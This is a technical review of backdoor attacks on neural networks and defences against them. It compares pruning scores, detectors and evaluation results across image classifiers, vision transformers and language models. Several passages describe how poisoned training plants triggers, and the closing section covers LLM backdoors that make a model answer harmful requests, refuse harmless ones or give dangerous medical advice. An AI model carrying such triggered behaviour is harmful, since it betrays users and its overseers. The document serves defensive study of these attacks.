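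The finding seems to conflict with *UNIT*, whose caps were less effective against Narcissus and COMBAT, another clean-label attack. The paper suggests that these attacks change the distribution of activations only very subtly. Both findings can be true, because TAC compares each image with its own triggered version, while *UNIT* sets its caps using only clean images. Suppose a channel's clean activations have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the trigger raises every one of them by 1.5. The channel's TAC is 1.5, which stands out if most other channels score close to zero. But a typical triggered activation is only 3.5, well within the clean range, so a cap set at four standard deviations above the mean would almost never take effect.

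The proxies had a further disadvantage with Narcissus. Pruning by the Lipschitz bound lowered clean accuracy by only 0.4 points and ASR by 1.8 points, so it removed little that either task needed. If the backdoor mostly uses existing units, there is no reason to expect their weights to look unusual.

### Clean-label backdoors

Correct labels on poisoned images do not alone make a backdoor hard to prune. In Xu, Koffas and colleagues' experiments, Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack had about the same average ASR after pruning as the patch and the blended image, and pruning by the Lipschitz bound reduced its ASR to 0.4%. In *UNIT*, pruning by clean activation and then fine-tuning left SIG, a clean-label attack that adds stripes to images, with an ASR of 1.0%.

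*Temporal Poisoning* reports a more discouraging result for spiking networks. Its clean-label trigger changes only the timing of the input signals. Pruning the neurons that fired least on clean inputs did not change the ASR in three of six combinations of dataset and network type. In the other three, the ASR fell by 12, 25 and 28 points, with standard errors of 11, 14 and 27 points over three training runs, so even these improvements may be largely due to chance.

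The paper's explanation is that a clean-label attack does not alter the weights directly, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that also do normal work. This explanation is incomplete, because the attacker in BadNets also changed only the training data, and *Fine-Pruning* still found dormant neurons there. The test did not include a version of the attack with wrong labels, which would have shown whether the labels made the difference. It also used a proxy score and left out the fine-tuning stage. The test is good evidence that low activity on clean inputs is a poor guide to this backdoor, but it does not test TAC.

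### Backdoors that spread over many units

An attacker who controls training can spread a backdoor over many units. Xu, Koffas and colleagues found that in that case pruning by TAC also lowers clean accuracy.

This limits what TAC can diagnose. A few channels with a very high TAC are good evidence of a backdoor, especially if the same trigger has little effect on a clean network. The absence of such channels is not evidence that a network is clean. Suppose a trigger has to raise the margin of the target class by 12, and every latent neuron involved has a weight difference of 1:

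| Neurons that share the work | Rise in each neuron | Total rise in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 12 |
| 400 | 0.03 | 12 |

The attack is equally strong in all three cases, but the highest TAC falls from 1.5 to 0.03. A cut-off based on the mean and standard deviation would add to the problem, because it can miss large groups of equally responsive units.

A researcher who has the trigger can still measure the ASR and add up the contributions of all the latent neurons, which total 12 however they are distributed. If the total is large and no neuron stands out, the researcher can diagnose a backdoor that is not localised. The scores are then correct, but they do not yield a short list of units to remove.

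### Triggers that the attacker never used

A backdoored network may also respond to triggers other than the one it learned during training. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (2020) describes how someone can use some human judgement to find other working triggers without having the original trigger or the training data. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets, two types of network and four attacks: the patch, the blended image, the warp and the input-dependent pattern.

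They first subtracted a network's average features on clean images from its average features on the same images with the trigger, then scaled the result to length 1 and called it the backdoor direction. Before scaling, the vector's entries are exactly the signed TACs of the layer's units.

To check that the direction matters, they moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along it in a network backdoored with a BadNets patch. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% after 60% of the distance that the real trigger would have moved each image's features, and to close to 100% at the full distance. This supports the assumption, from the section on defining the scores, that adding the signed TAC to clean features imitates the trigger. It also shows that the whole pattern of changes is enough to cause the wrong answer, although it does not test any single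 unit.

Abad and colleagues then looked for other small changes to each image that led to the target class and moved the features in the same direction. Across all 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack, these alternative triggers worked on between 63% and 100% of images. They often worked after a repair, too:

| Repair method | ASR of the original trigger | ASR of alternative triggers |
|---|---|---|
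| BAN | 8–21% | 74–87% |
| NAD | 7–10% | 63–85% |

*Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) likewise reports that after defences lower the ASR, neurons related to the backdoor still behave much as they did before. A low ASR for one trigger is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

It is less clear that the alternative triggers all work through the backdoor. Abad and colleagues optimised a separate change for each image, which could alter each pixel by up to an eighth of the brightness range. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a search that ignored the backdoor direction and aimed only for the target class did just as well, with success rates of 94% to 100%. They acknowledge that such a search may exploit weaknesses unrelated to the backdoor, and they added the direction to rule this out. But the direction points strongly towards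 the target class, so almost any change that makes an image look like that class would move the features partly along it. Movement along the direction therefore does not prove that the backdoor is responsible. Running the same search on clean networks would show how much of the success does not depend on poisoning.

If even some of the alternative triggers do use the backdoor, a score computed with one trigger can miss part of it. Suppose a network has two channels in an early layer that detect different patterns, and both pass their signals to the same latent neuron:

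| Unit | Change under trigger A | Change under trigger B |
|---|---|---|
| Early channel 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Early channel 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Latent neuron | 3 | 3 |

The attacker trained the network with trigger A, so a researcher computes TAC with trigger A. Channel 1 gets the highest score and channel 2 gets zero. Removing channel 1 stops trigger A completely, so the backdoor would seem to be gone in a test with trigger A, but trigger B still works. Removing the latent neuron would stop both triggers, but that neuron ranks second, and ordinary classification may need it.

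In this example, a score from one trigger carries over to another in the later layer but not in the earlier one. Iwahana and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* when they compared the signed TAC vectors of two triggers with the same purpose in a language model. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. From the middle layers onwards, it was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and reached 0.6 to 0.8 for some pairs of different types, such as a word and a style. It varied much more in the lower layers. They note that the vectors may be similar partly because both triggers make the model give the same kind of answer.

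Even these fairly high values allow large differences between individual units. The squared cosine similarity is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. At a similarity of 0.8, 64% of the squared length of the second trigger's TAC lies along the first's, and at 0.6 only 36% does. Two triggers can therefore change a network's activations in broadly the same direction and still have quite different units at the top of their rankings.

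## How does reliability depend on the layer, the network and the dataset?

Most of the evidence comes from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and much of it from their last few layers. Results from other layers, networks and datasets are scarcer and often inconsistent.

### How the trigger's signal builds up with depth

A channel in an early layer covers only a small area of the image, so it can detect an edge or a colour but little that is unique to the trigger. Later layers combine these responses. Suppose a patch raises four first-layer channels from 0 to 1 at the same spot, and ordinary images often raise one or two of them but rarely all four. A second-layer channel that computes $\max(0,\ a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4-3)$ then responds to the patch and almost nothing else, even though none of the four first-layer channels detects the trigger on its own. Gu and colleagues suspected something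 like this in their traffic-sign detector.

Zheng and colleagues plot TAC for each layer. These plots are more useful for finding outliers within a layer than for following this build-up from layer to layer, because TAC is an L2 norm, which also depends on the size of the feature map.

In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2024) compared whole layers instead of single channels. They planted six backdoors in ResNet-18 and in MobileNetV2, a smaller network, on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. At each layer, they averaged the features of clean images from the target class, then measured the cosine similarity between this average and the features of other images, both clean and triggered, that the network assigned to that class.

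In the second half of the network, the clean images moved towards the average first and the triggered ones followed. The gap between the two groups was therefore widest at one layer, which Jebreel and colleagues call the critical layer. It sometimes came before the last layer. In a MobileNetV2 with a BadNets patch on traffic signs, the two groups had become similar again by the last layer before the classifier.

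This does not mean that researchers should compute TAC at the critical layer. Jebreel and colleagues compare a triggered image with clean images of the target class, whereas TAC compares it with its own clean version. Suppose the target is "bird", and each layer has just two features:

| Layer | Clean truck | Triggered truck | Average clean bird | Gap in similarity to the average bird | Size of the change caused by the trigger |
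|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (1, 0) | (1, 0.2) | (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| Last | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1.4 |

In the middle layer, the trigger has hardly changed the truck's features, so the gap between them and a bird's mostly reflects the difference between trucks and birds. In the last layer, the trigger has changed the truck's features the most, making them identical to a bird's, so no gap remains. The critical layer is a good place to detect triggered images, but its units do not necessarily respond most strongly to the trigger.

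The choice of layer seems to matter a lot for detecting triggered images. On CIFAR-10, a detector that used the estimated critical layer and its neighbours caught 98.1% of triggered images, with false alarms on 1.3% of clean images. Activation clustering, an older method that uses the layer before the classifier, caught 96.9%, with false alarms on 31.8%. On traffic signs, the first detector caught 100% with false alarms on 5.9%, while activation clustering caught 24.7% with false alarms on 12.3%. The two methods differ in more than their layers, but Jebreel and colleagues report that their choice of layer also benefits other detectors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) illustrates that the separation between inputs with and without a trigger can grow with depth in language models too.

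### Why many studies score only the last layers

Iwahana and colleagues compute TAC only at the latent layer, because the effects of earlier units accumulate there before they reach the classifier. It is also the layer where a unit's contribution has an exact value, and scoring a single layer avoids having to put different layers on a common scale.

The drawback is that the scores show where the trigger's signal arrives but not where it comes from. If one early channel detects a patch and raises the activations of 100 latent neurons, a ranking of the latent layer contains 100 suspicious units, although switching off the early channel would be enough to disable the backdoor. Pruning earlier layers can also work better, as it did in the *Neural Cleanse* experiments.

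### Skip connections

In a ResNet, it is harder to say which layer is responsible for a backdoor, because each block adds its input to whatever its own filters compute:

$$z_i = f(z_{i-1}) + z_{i-1} .$$

The second term is called the skip connection. Here is how a trigger might change one channel over three successive blocks, leaving out the ReLUs:

| Block | Change arriving through the skip connection | Change added by the block's filters | Change in the output |
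|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A score based on the output is highest for block 3, but most of the signal comes from block 1. Scoring only the change that each block's filters add avoids this mistake.

In *Backdoor Defense via Suppressing Model Shortcuts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested how much backdoors depend on skip connections. They multiplied the skip term in one block of a trained ResNet-18 by a factor $\gamma$, which they gradually lowered from 1 to 0. On CIFAR-10, lowering $\gamma$ could reduce the ASR of the BadNets patch and the warp faster than it reduced clean accuracy, especially in two middle blocks. The two attacks depended on similar blocks.

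Removing the skip connection from the most important block reduced the ASR of all four tested attacks to zero on CIFAR-10, but clean accuracy fell to between 13% and 22%, so the attacks may have failed only because the network had stopped working. The result for the patch on traffic signs is more convincing because ASR fell from 95.4% to 0.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 98.3% to 97.6%.

When Yang and colleagues instead weakened all the skip connections during training, ASR hardly changed. The network can apparently learn to send the trigger's signal another way. A layer that is essential to the backdoor in one trained network may therefore not be essential to the same attack in another.

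### The same scores on other networks

The best cut-off for Lipschitz pruning was about $u = 9$ standard deviations for VGG-16, compared with the usual 3 to 4. Zheng and colleagues found this by testing BadNets backdoors in ResNets, VGGs and SENets (networks that can turn whole channels up or down for each image). Pruning also worked over a wider range of cut-offs in the VGGs and SENets than in the ResNets.

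A high $u$ means that the scores of the channels worth pruning lie unusually far from the rest, not that the backdoor is stronger. By Cantelli's inequality, $u = 9$ can flag at most one channel in 82 in any layer, which limits it to 47 of the 4,224 channels in VGG-16. If removing so few channels was enough to stop the attack, the bound must have ranked some of the important ones near the top. This is good evidence for the ranking in that network, at least for a patch. But a defender would not know that VGG-16 needs a value of 9. They could use clean images to detect a cut-off that damages the network, but not one that leaves the backdoor in place.

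Iwahana and colleagues tested five scores on both ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-50. These are averages over six attacks on CIFAR-10:

| Score | ASR, ResNet-18 | ASR, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean activation, with fine-tuning | 19.6% | 13.6% | 93.5% | 91.4% |
| Weight change, with fine-tuning | 47.4% | 27.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| Lipschitz bound | 29.3% | 9.8% | 75.7% | 50.4% |
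| Sensitivity to weight changes | 49.3% | 25.0% | 89.9% | 33.8% |
| Unlearning and recovery | 62.7% | 41.0% | 93.6% | 57.6% |

The ASR was lower on ResNet-50 for every score, but the three methods without fine-tuning also badly damaged the network, so the lower ASR doesn't show that the scores worked better there. After pruning by sensitivity, for example, the warp's ASR was 0%, but clean accuracy was only 12.4%. The paper lists different settings for each dataset but not for each network, so the ResNet-50 results may partly reflect settings that suited ResNet-18.

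Individual results also changed a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. Unlearning and recovery reduced the ASR of BadNets to 6.9% on ResNet-18 but left it at 100% on ResNet-50. Clean accuracy on ResNet-50 also barely changed, so the method probably pruned almost no units that mattered to either measure.

### Three evaluations of Lipschitz pruning

Zheng and colleagues reported that Lipschitz pruning left an average ASR of 2.81% on CIFAR-10 and 1.89% on Tiny ImageNet. Iwahana and colleagues got 29.33% on CIFAR-10, 51.96% on traffic signs and 1.84% on Tiny ImageNet. These averages cover different sets of attacks. The next table compares the four attacks that both papers share with Xu, Koffas and colleagues:

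| Dataset | Evaluation | Patch | Blended image | Warp | Input-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Zheng and colleagues | 1.4% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iwahana and colleagues | 33.1% | 30.5% | 100% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Xu, Koffas and colleagues | 49.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Traffic signs | Iwahana and colleagues | 93.0% | 99.4% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Traffic signs | Xu, Koffas and colleagues | 0.5% | 0.0% | 18.1% | 14.6% |
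| Tiny ImageNet | Zheng and colleagues | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Iwahana and colleagues | 0.3% | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| ImageNet200 | Xu, Koffas and colleagues | 64.9% | 23.4% | 99.8% | 84.5% |

ImageNet200 is a set of larger photographs in 200 classes. The ImageNet200 results use InceptionNeXt-Small, a more recent design than the ResNet-18 used in all the other rows.

Only the input-dependent trigger gave consistent results on ResNet-18, with an ASR below 15% in all seven tests. The warp's ASR was 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 99.8% on ImageNet200 in the same paper, but the two tests also differed in network, image size and training method. The number of classes probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Tiny ImageNet also has 200 classes and the warp's ASR there was below 2% in both evaluations.

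Clean accuracy helps to explain how the pruning failed. Pruning wrecked Iwahana and colleagues' traffic-sign network with the warp, where clean accuracy fell to 20.59%, as it had wrecked their CIFAR-10 network. Zheng and colleagues also saw the ASR of some attacks jump to 100% when they set $u$ close to zero and pruned nearly every channel. But with the blended image on traffic signs, clean accuracy was still 92.3% and the backdoor was intact. The pruning had therefore removed too few channels or the wrong ones. A higher $u$ might have saved the network with the warp but would not have helped against the blended image.

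On Tiny ImageNet, Zheng and colleagues and Iwahana and colleagues agree on the ASR but not on the loss of clean accuracy, which averaged 1.0 point in the original evaluation and 9.6 points in the later one. A likely reason is that the later evaluation used a lower cut-off, $u = 3$ instead of $u = 5$, which prunes more channels.

### What could explain the gaps

The three evaluations differ in several ways:

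| Setting | Zheng and colleagues | Iwahana and colleagues | Xu, Koffas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on CIFAR-10 | 3×3 pixels | Picture of a sunflower | 3×3 pixels |
| Share of training images poisoned | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Passes through the CIFAR-10 training set | 150 | 100 | 200 |
| Initial learning rate on CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Cut-off on CIFAR-10 | $u = 3$ | $u = 3$ | Default of the original code |
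| Code for the defence | Original | BackdoorBench version | Original |

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The blended images also differed. Iwahana and colleagues used a picture, while Xu, Koffas and colleagues used random noise.

Some of these differences cannot explain the CIFAR-10 results. The first two evaluations used the same poisoning rate and $u$, but their results for the warp were opposite. The size of the clean sample cannot be the reason either, because the Lipschitz bound needs no images. The sunflower may have made the patch harder to remove, but Xu, Koffas and colleagues got an even worse result with a plain 3×3 patch.

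That leaves the training and the code. Training could matter a great deal because it determines the weights used to compute the bound. The code would be easy to check by running both versions on the same trained networks, since Zheng and colleagues report that pruning a ResNet-18 takes less than three seconds on an ordinary processor.

### Testing the ranking or the whole defence

A good ranking can fail if the cut-off is bad, so the ASR after pruning tests a score only indirectly. Fine-tuning makes the test even less direct.

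Of these cross-dataset comparisons, only TAC coverage tests the rankings themselves. Iwahana and colleagues found that coverage dropped for unlearning and recovery on Tiny ImageNet. This is direct evidence, though only for the latent layer, that a score's agreement with TAC can depend on the dataset. Zheng and colleagues' per-layer plots also test a score directly, but only on CIFAR-10.

Pruning tests a ranking better when it is repeated at many cut-offs. Zheng and colleagues plotted ASR and clean accuracy over a range of $u$ for each attack on CIFAR-10. If some value gives a low ASR and a high clean accuracy, the ranking is useful, even if a defender would struggle to find that value. A similar plot for the warp in Iwahana and colleagues' networks would show whether the bound ranked the wrong channels highest or $u = 3$ was too low.

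### Datasets with more classes

In two independent evaluations, pruning by sensitivity to weight changes was much less effective against the warp on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. It reduced the warp's ASR to between 0.5% and 1.5% on CIFAR-10 in all three papers, but on Tiny ImageNet it left an ASR of 87.0% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment and 99.1% in Iwahana and colleagues'. Pruning therefore does not always remove the warp easily, although most of the CIFAR-10 results suggest that it does. The cause of the difference is unclear, because Tiny ImageNet has larger images and more classes, and networks classify it much less accurately.

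*BackdoorBench* (2024) compares 16 defences against 12 attacks on four datasets. Most defences did clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three, by a measure that combines the fall in ASR with the loss of clean accuracy. Repaired networks also gave triggered images their correct class less often as the number of classes rose, from CIFAR-10 (10 classes) to traffic signs (43), CIFAR-100 (100) and Tiny ImageNet (200). The paper attributes this to the correct class being harder to recover among more candidates.

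Ordinary errors explain part of this result. An unpoisoned network in *BackdoorBench* classifies 93.7% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 57.8% of Tiny ImageNet images. Even a perfect repair would therefore leave about 42% of triggered Tiny ImageNet images in the wrong class. Traffic signs are better evidence for the paper's explanation, because recovery was worse there than on CIFAR-10 even though unpoisoned networks classify 98.1% of traffic signs correctly.

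More classes also make it easier for a damaged network to have a low ASR. A network that guesses at random assigns 10% of triggered images to the target class on CIFAR-10, but only 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Iwahana and colleagues used the Lipschitz bound to prune a Tiny ImageNet network backdoored with a BadNets patch. Its ASR fell to 0.3%, but its clean accuracy also fell, from 62.0% to 35.1%, so damage to the network may account for some of the drop in ASR.

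### The poisoning rate

At the same poisoning rate, the target class has more triggered images per clean image when the dataset has more classes. Suppose there are $C$ equally common classes, and the attacker poisons a share $\rho$ of the training set and labels those images as the target class. The target class then contains about $\rho C$ triggered images for every clean one. At a rate of 10%, that ratio is one on CIFAR-10 and twenty on Tiny ImageNet. This might make the trigger's channels easier to find on Tiny ImageNet, but none of these papers tests that.

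Zheng and colleagues varied the rate on CIFAR-10 and concluded that it has little effect on Lipschitz pruning. They write that the clean-label attack was hardest to remove at a rate of 1%, with an ASR of about 10% after pruning. Their table has that result at a rate of 10% instead:

| Rate given in the table | Patch after pruning | Clean-label after pruning | Blended image after pruning | Blended image before pruning |
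|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 6.0% | 2.3% | 100% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 0.8% | 83.6% |

The labels of the first and last rows are probably swapped. The patch and clean-label results in the "1%" row are identical to those in the paper's main experiment, which used a rate of 10%. The blended image also had its lowest ASR before pruning in the "10%" row, which would be odd if that row had ten times as many poisoned images as the "1%" row. If the labels are swapped, the clean-label attack became steadily harder to remove as the rate fell, but the patch and the blended image followed no such trend.

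*BackdoorBench* reports the opposite trend. For most attacks, the ASR after Lipschitz pruning rose with the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 10%. *BackdoorBench* suggests that a higher rate involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes them harder to prune without losing clean accuracy. This would be consistent with how the cut-off works, since $u = 3$ can miss a group that makes up a tenth of a layer or more. But the ASR without any defence also rose with the rate in most cases, so part of the trend may reflect stronger attacks.

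Other scores can benefit from a higher poisoning rate. Pruning by sensitivity worked fairly well at all five rates in *BackdoorBench*, except against a few attacks. Against SIG, it removed 328 neurons at a rate of 5% and 466 at 10%. The paper's explanation is that heavier poisoning makes the backdoor more pronounced and its neurons easier to identify.

When networks were pruned by clean activation and then fine-tuned, the ASR first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Fine-tuning alone produced a similar curve, so the pruning score is probably not the cause. In the example *BackdoorBench* examines, the backdoored network classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly before fine-tuning at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning therefore had more errors to correct at the higher rate and changed the network more.

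### The size of the clean sample

Published comparisons don't clearly show the benefit that more clean images should bring to scores that depend on them. Three papers report experiments that pruned a BadNets network on CIFAR-10 by clean activation and then fine-tuned it. The attack success rate was 3.0% with 500 clean images in Zheng and colleagues' experiment. With about 2,500, it was 71.7% in Xu, Koffas and colleagues' experiment and 100% in Iwahana and colleagues'. Other differences between the experiments evidently mattered more than the number of clean images.

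Varying the sample within one experiment is more informative. When Yang and colleagues gave their defence more clean images, ASR fell and clean accuracy rose. But their defence uses these images only for fine-tuning, so the result is not evidence of how many images are needed to score a unit. More data can also make a defence worse if its settings don't suit the larger sample, which may be why Lin and colleagues had to use a smaller sample for unlearning and recovery.

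### Variation between training runs

A defence can work better on one network than on another trained in the same way. The attack can vary too, because attackers usually choose at random which images to poison. *BackdoorBench* notes that ASR often fluctuates a lot between repetitions. The method of choosing the images affected the ASR at a poisoning rate of 1%, but most methods gave similar results at 10%.

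An average over a few runs can be misleading if pruning tends either to work or to fail completely. *Temporal Poisoning* reports an average fall in ASR of 28 points, with a standard error of 27. Three runs would give almost exactly these figures if the ASR fell by 84 points in one and not at all in the other two, in which case the average would describe none of the three networks.

The tables in the three evaluations of Lipschitz pruning give only one ASR for each attack, with no measure of spread. If a defence fails on one trained network in three, a single run has a two-in-three chance of missing the failure, and five runs still have a 13% chance. Bad luck in one run could explain an isolated failure, but it is less likely to explain the failure on the warping attack in Iwahana and colleagues' experiments, because pruning wrecked the network on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

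## Do these scores work beyond convolutional image classifiers?

Transformers, which are used in today's language models and many image classifiers, have no channels or feature maps. A transformer splits its input into tokens (pieces of text or small patches of an image) and keeps a vector for each one. In every layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and then a block of neurons called the MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the token's vector, a running total called the residual stream.

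Researchers have scored four kinds of unit in transformers:

- Neuron: a single number, either inside an MLP or in the residual stream.
- Attention head: one of the parts that decide which tokens receive information from which others.
- Direction: a fixed combination of many neurons. Its activation is how far the vector extends along it.
- Sparse autoencoder feature: a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a vector $x$ as $b + \sum_j h_j d_j$, where the $d_j$ are directions from a large learned dictionary. Training keeps most of the weights $h_j$ at zero for any one input, and $h_j$ is the activation of feature $j$.

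### A backdoor direction in vision transformers

In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) studied 12-layer image transformers that *BackdoorBench* provides ready-made. At each layer, they collected the neurons' signed TACs into one vector, as Abad, Franch and colleagues did to find their backdoor direction. They did this once for all tokens together and once for only the class token, an extra token whose final vector goes to the classifier.

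They then added the vector to clean images and subtracted it from triggered ones. These are averages over 33 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, all with an ASR of at least 90%:

| Intervention at one layer | Class token only | All tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Adding it: clean images sent to the target class | 67.6% | 93.7% |
| Subtracting it: triggered images classified correctly | 21.3% | 53.8% |

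Without the subtraction, the networks classified 2.1% of triggered images correctly.

A third test removed the direction from the weights. With $\hat r$ as the direction scaled to length 1, every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream becomes

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat r\,\hat r^\top W ,$$

so that it can no longer write anything along $\hat r$. This lowered the average ASR from 97.7% to 6.7% and clean accuracy only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The blended image on CIFAR-100 was the only attack to keep an ASR above 5%.

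However, removing the direction also seems to make the network miss images of the target class, which clean accuracy does not show. The detailed results include a recall figure that seems to cover only the target class, since on CIFAR-100 it is always a whole percentage, as it would be for the 100 test images of one class. At a poisoning rate of 5%, removing the direction lowered this recall from 90% to 0% for the Trojan attack and from 75% to 14% for the warp. A network that never predicts the target class must have an ASR of zero. The result for SSBA is more convincing, because ASR fell from 98.0% to 0.1% while recall fell only from 89% to 74%.

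The layer at which the direction starts to work depends on the trigger. With fixed triggers, such as a patch or a blended picture, adding the all-token vector worked from the earliest layers, because these triggers change the same tokens in the same way in every image. In those layers, it worked less well for the warp and the input-dependent pattern. The class-token vector had almost no effect in early layers, then its effect rose sharply over two or three layers. The rise came earlier for faint triggers that cover the whole image than for fixed ones. For SSBA, it came around the fifth or sixth layer on all three datasets. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that the network can recognise a faint, spread-out trigger in each token separately, whereas a fixed pattern looks different in different places.

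### Why each neuron's score can be modest

The layers of a transformer read from and write to the residual stream through weight matrices, so nothing forces a feature to line up with a single neuron. In these networks each token has 768 numbers. Suppose a trigger moves the class token by a distance of 10, spread evenly over all 768, and each number normally varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. Each number then shifts by only

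$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 0.36 ,$$

about a third of its normal variation, and no neuron stands out. Along the direction itself, the shift is 10 and the standard deviation is still 1, so the trigger is unmistakable.

### Attention heads

Some scores for attention heads measure how the heads respond to a trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in certain heads of backdoored models, other tokens attend far more to the trigger's tokens than they do in clean models. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) finds that triggers make some heads produce highly consistent attention patterns.

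Other scores measure contribution. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes one that averages how much disabling a head affects the attacker's target label. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaces a head's attention with equal attention to the current token and all earlier ones, so information still flows but the head no longer selects it. Doing this to a single head in the layers that mattered most reduced ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the trigger. A single head may matter this much because heads are much larger units than neurons.

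### BadActs and the cost of counting neurons

*BadActs* scores whole inputs, because a defender without the trigger doesn't know which neurons to watch. It takes the outputs of every transformer block, $N$ neurons in all, and computes the share that lie within three standard deviations of their clean mean:

$$\text{NAS}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\,|a_i(x) - \mu_i| \le 3\sigma_i\,\bigr].$$

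A low value marks the input as suspicious. Across four text datasets and four triggers, the average AUROC for separating triggered from clean texts was 95.8%. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, it was 98.8% when the trigger was rare words and 98.0% when it was a fixed sentence, but only 88.8% for a sentence structure and 87.4% for a writing style.

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) object in *DUP* that this statistic is too coarse. It treats a neuron 3.1 standard deviations from its mean the same as one 30 away, and ignores one at 2.9. In the example with 768 neurons, about 2.1 neurons are expected to fall outside the range by chance without the trigger, and only about 3.5 with it, although the shift along the direction is ten standard deviations.

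Their own detector selects the three layers that best separate the classes of clean texts. There it computes the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how neurons vary together, so many small shifts in an unusual combination can add up. It also measures how the representation changes from layer to layer. This is how the two detectors compared on SST-2, with cut-offs that raised false alarms on about 5% to 8% of clean texts:

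| Model and trigger | BadActs: AUROC | BadActs: triggered texts missed | Hu and colleagues: AUROC | Hu and colleagues: triggered texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rare words | 99.1% | 0.3% | 100% | 0% |
| BERT, sentence structure | 72.8% | 91.7% | 90.3% | 44.0% |
| LLaMA 3B, rare words | 87.6% | 82.6% | 94.4% | 32.1% |
| Qwen 3B, rare words | 94.2% | 83.2% | 98.3% | 0.4% |

On Qwen, BadActs missed most of the triggered texts at this cut-off despite its high AUROC, which shows how misleading a high AUROC can be. But the cut-off is stricter than the one BadActs was designed for, which allows false alarms on about 20% of clean texts because the next step repairs flagged inputs rather than rejects them. The new detector also differs from BadActs in its layers, distance measure and layer-to-layer measure, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from dropping the counting.

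### Comparing two models or two inputs

TAC compares two inputs in one model. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, instead give the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one. They rank each autoencoder feature by the size of its average shift,

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(p_j) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(p_j)\bigr),$$

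where $z_i(p_j)$ is the activation of feature $i$ on triggered prompt $p_j$.

Measurements by Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, show how the two comparisons differ. They recorded features of Gemma-2-9B, a language model, in all four combinations of clean or backdoored model and clean or triggered input. The first four rows are theirs, and the last is an invented feature that recognises the trigger's words in any model:

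| Feature | Clean model, clean input | Clean model, triggered | Backdoored model, clean input | Backdoored model, triggered | Difference between models | Difference between inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Suppressed | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 | −14.9 | −13.0 |
| Mixed | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 | 26.8 | 24.2 |
| Weight-modified | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 0.3 |
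| Trigger's words | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Comparing the backdoored and clean models on triggered inputs leaves out features that merely respond to the trigger's words, but picks up features that training changed for every input. Comparing triggered and clean inputs in the backdoored model does the opposite. Subtracting the trigger's effect in the clean model from its effect in the backdoored model removes both kinds of feature.

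The shifts also depend on the choice of clean model. Mahmoud and colleagues use the original model from before the attacker's fine-tuning, so their shifts may include the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. Comparing against a copy fine-tuned on clean data would largely cancel these effects.

### Features shared by different backdoors

Mahmoud and colleagues tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors included answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, and giving dangerous medical advice when the prompt names a certain country. In Qwen3-8B, they listed the ten features that shifted most for each of three backdoors, and five features appeared on at least two lists. Three random lists of ten from a dictionary of about 65,000 features would almost never overlap, but features that change under any fine-tuning could also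 produce this overlap.

They therefore changed the features directly, and did so in backdoors that had played no part in choosing them. The table gives results for three of the five:

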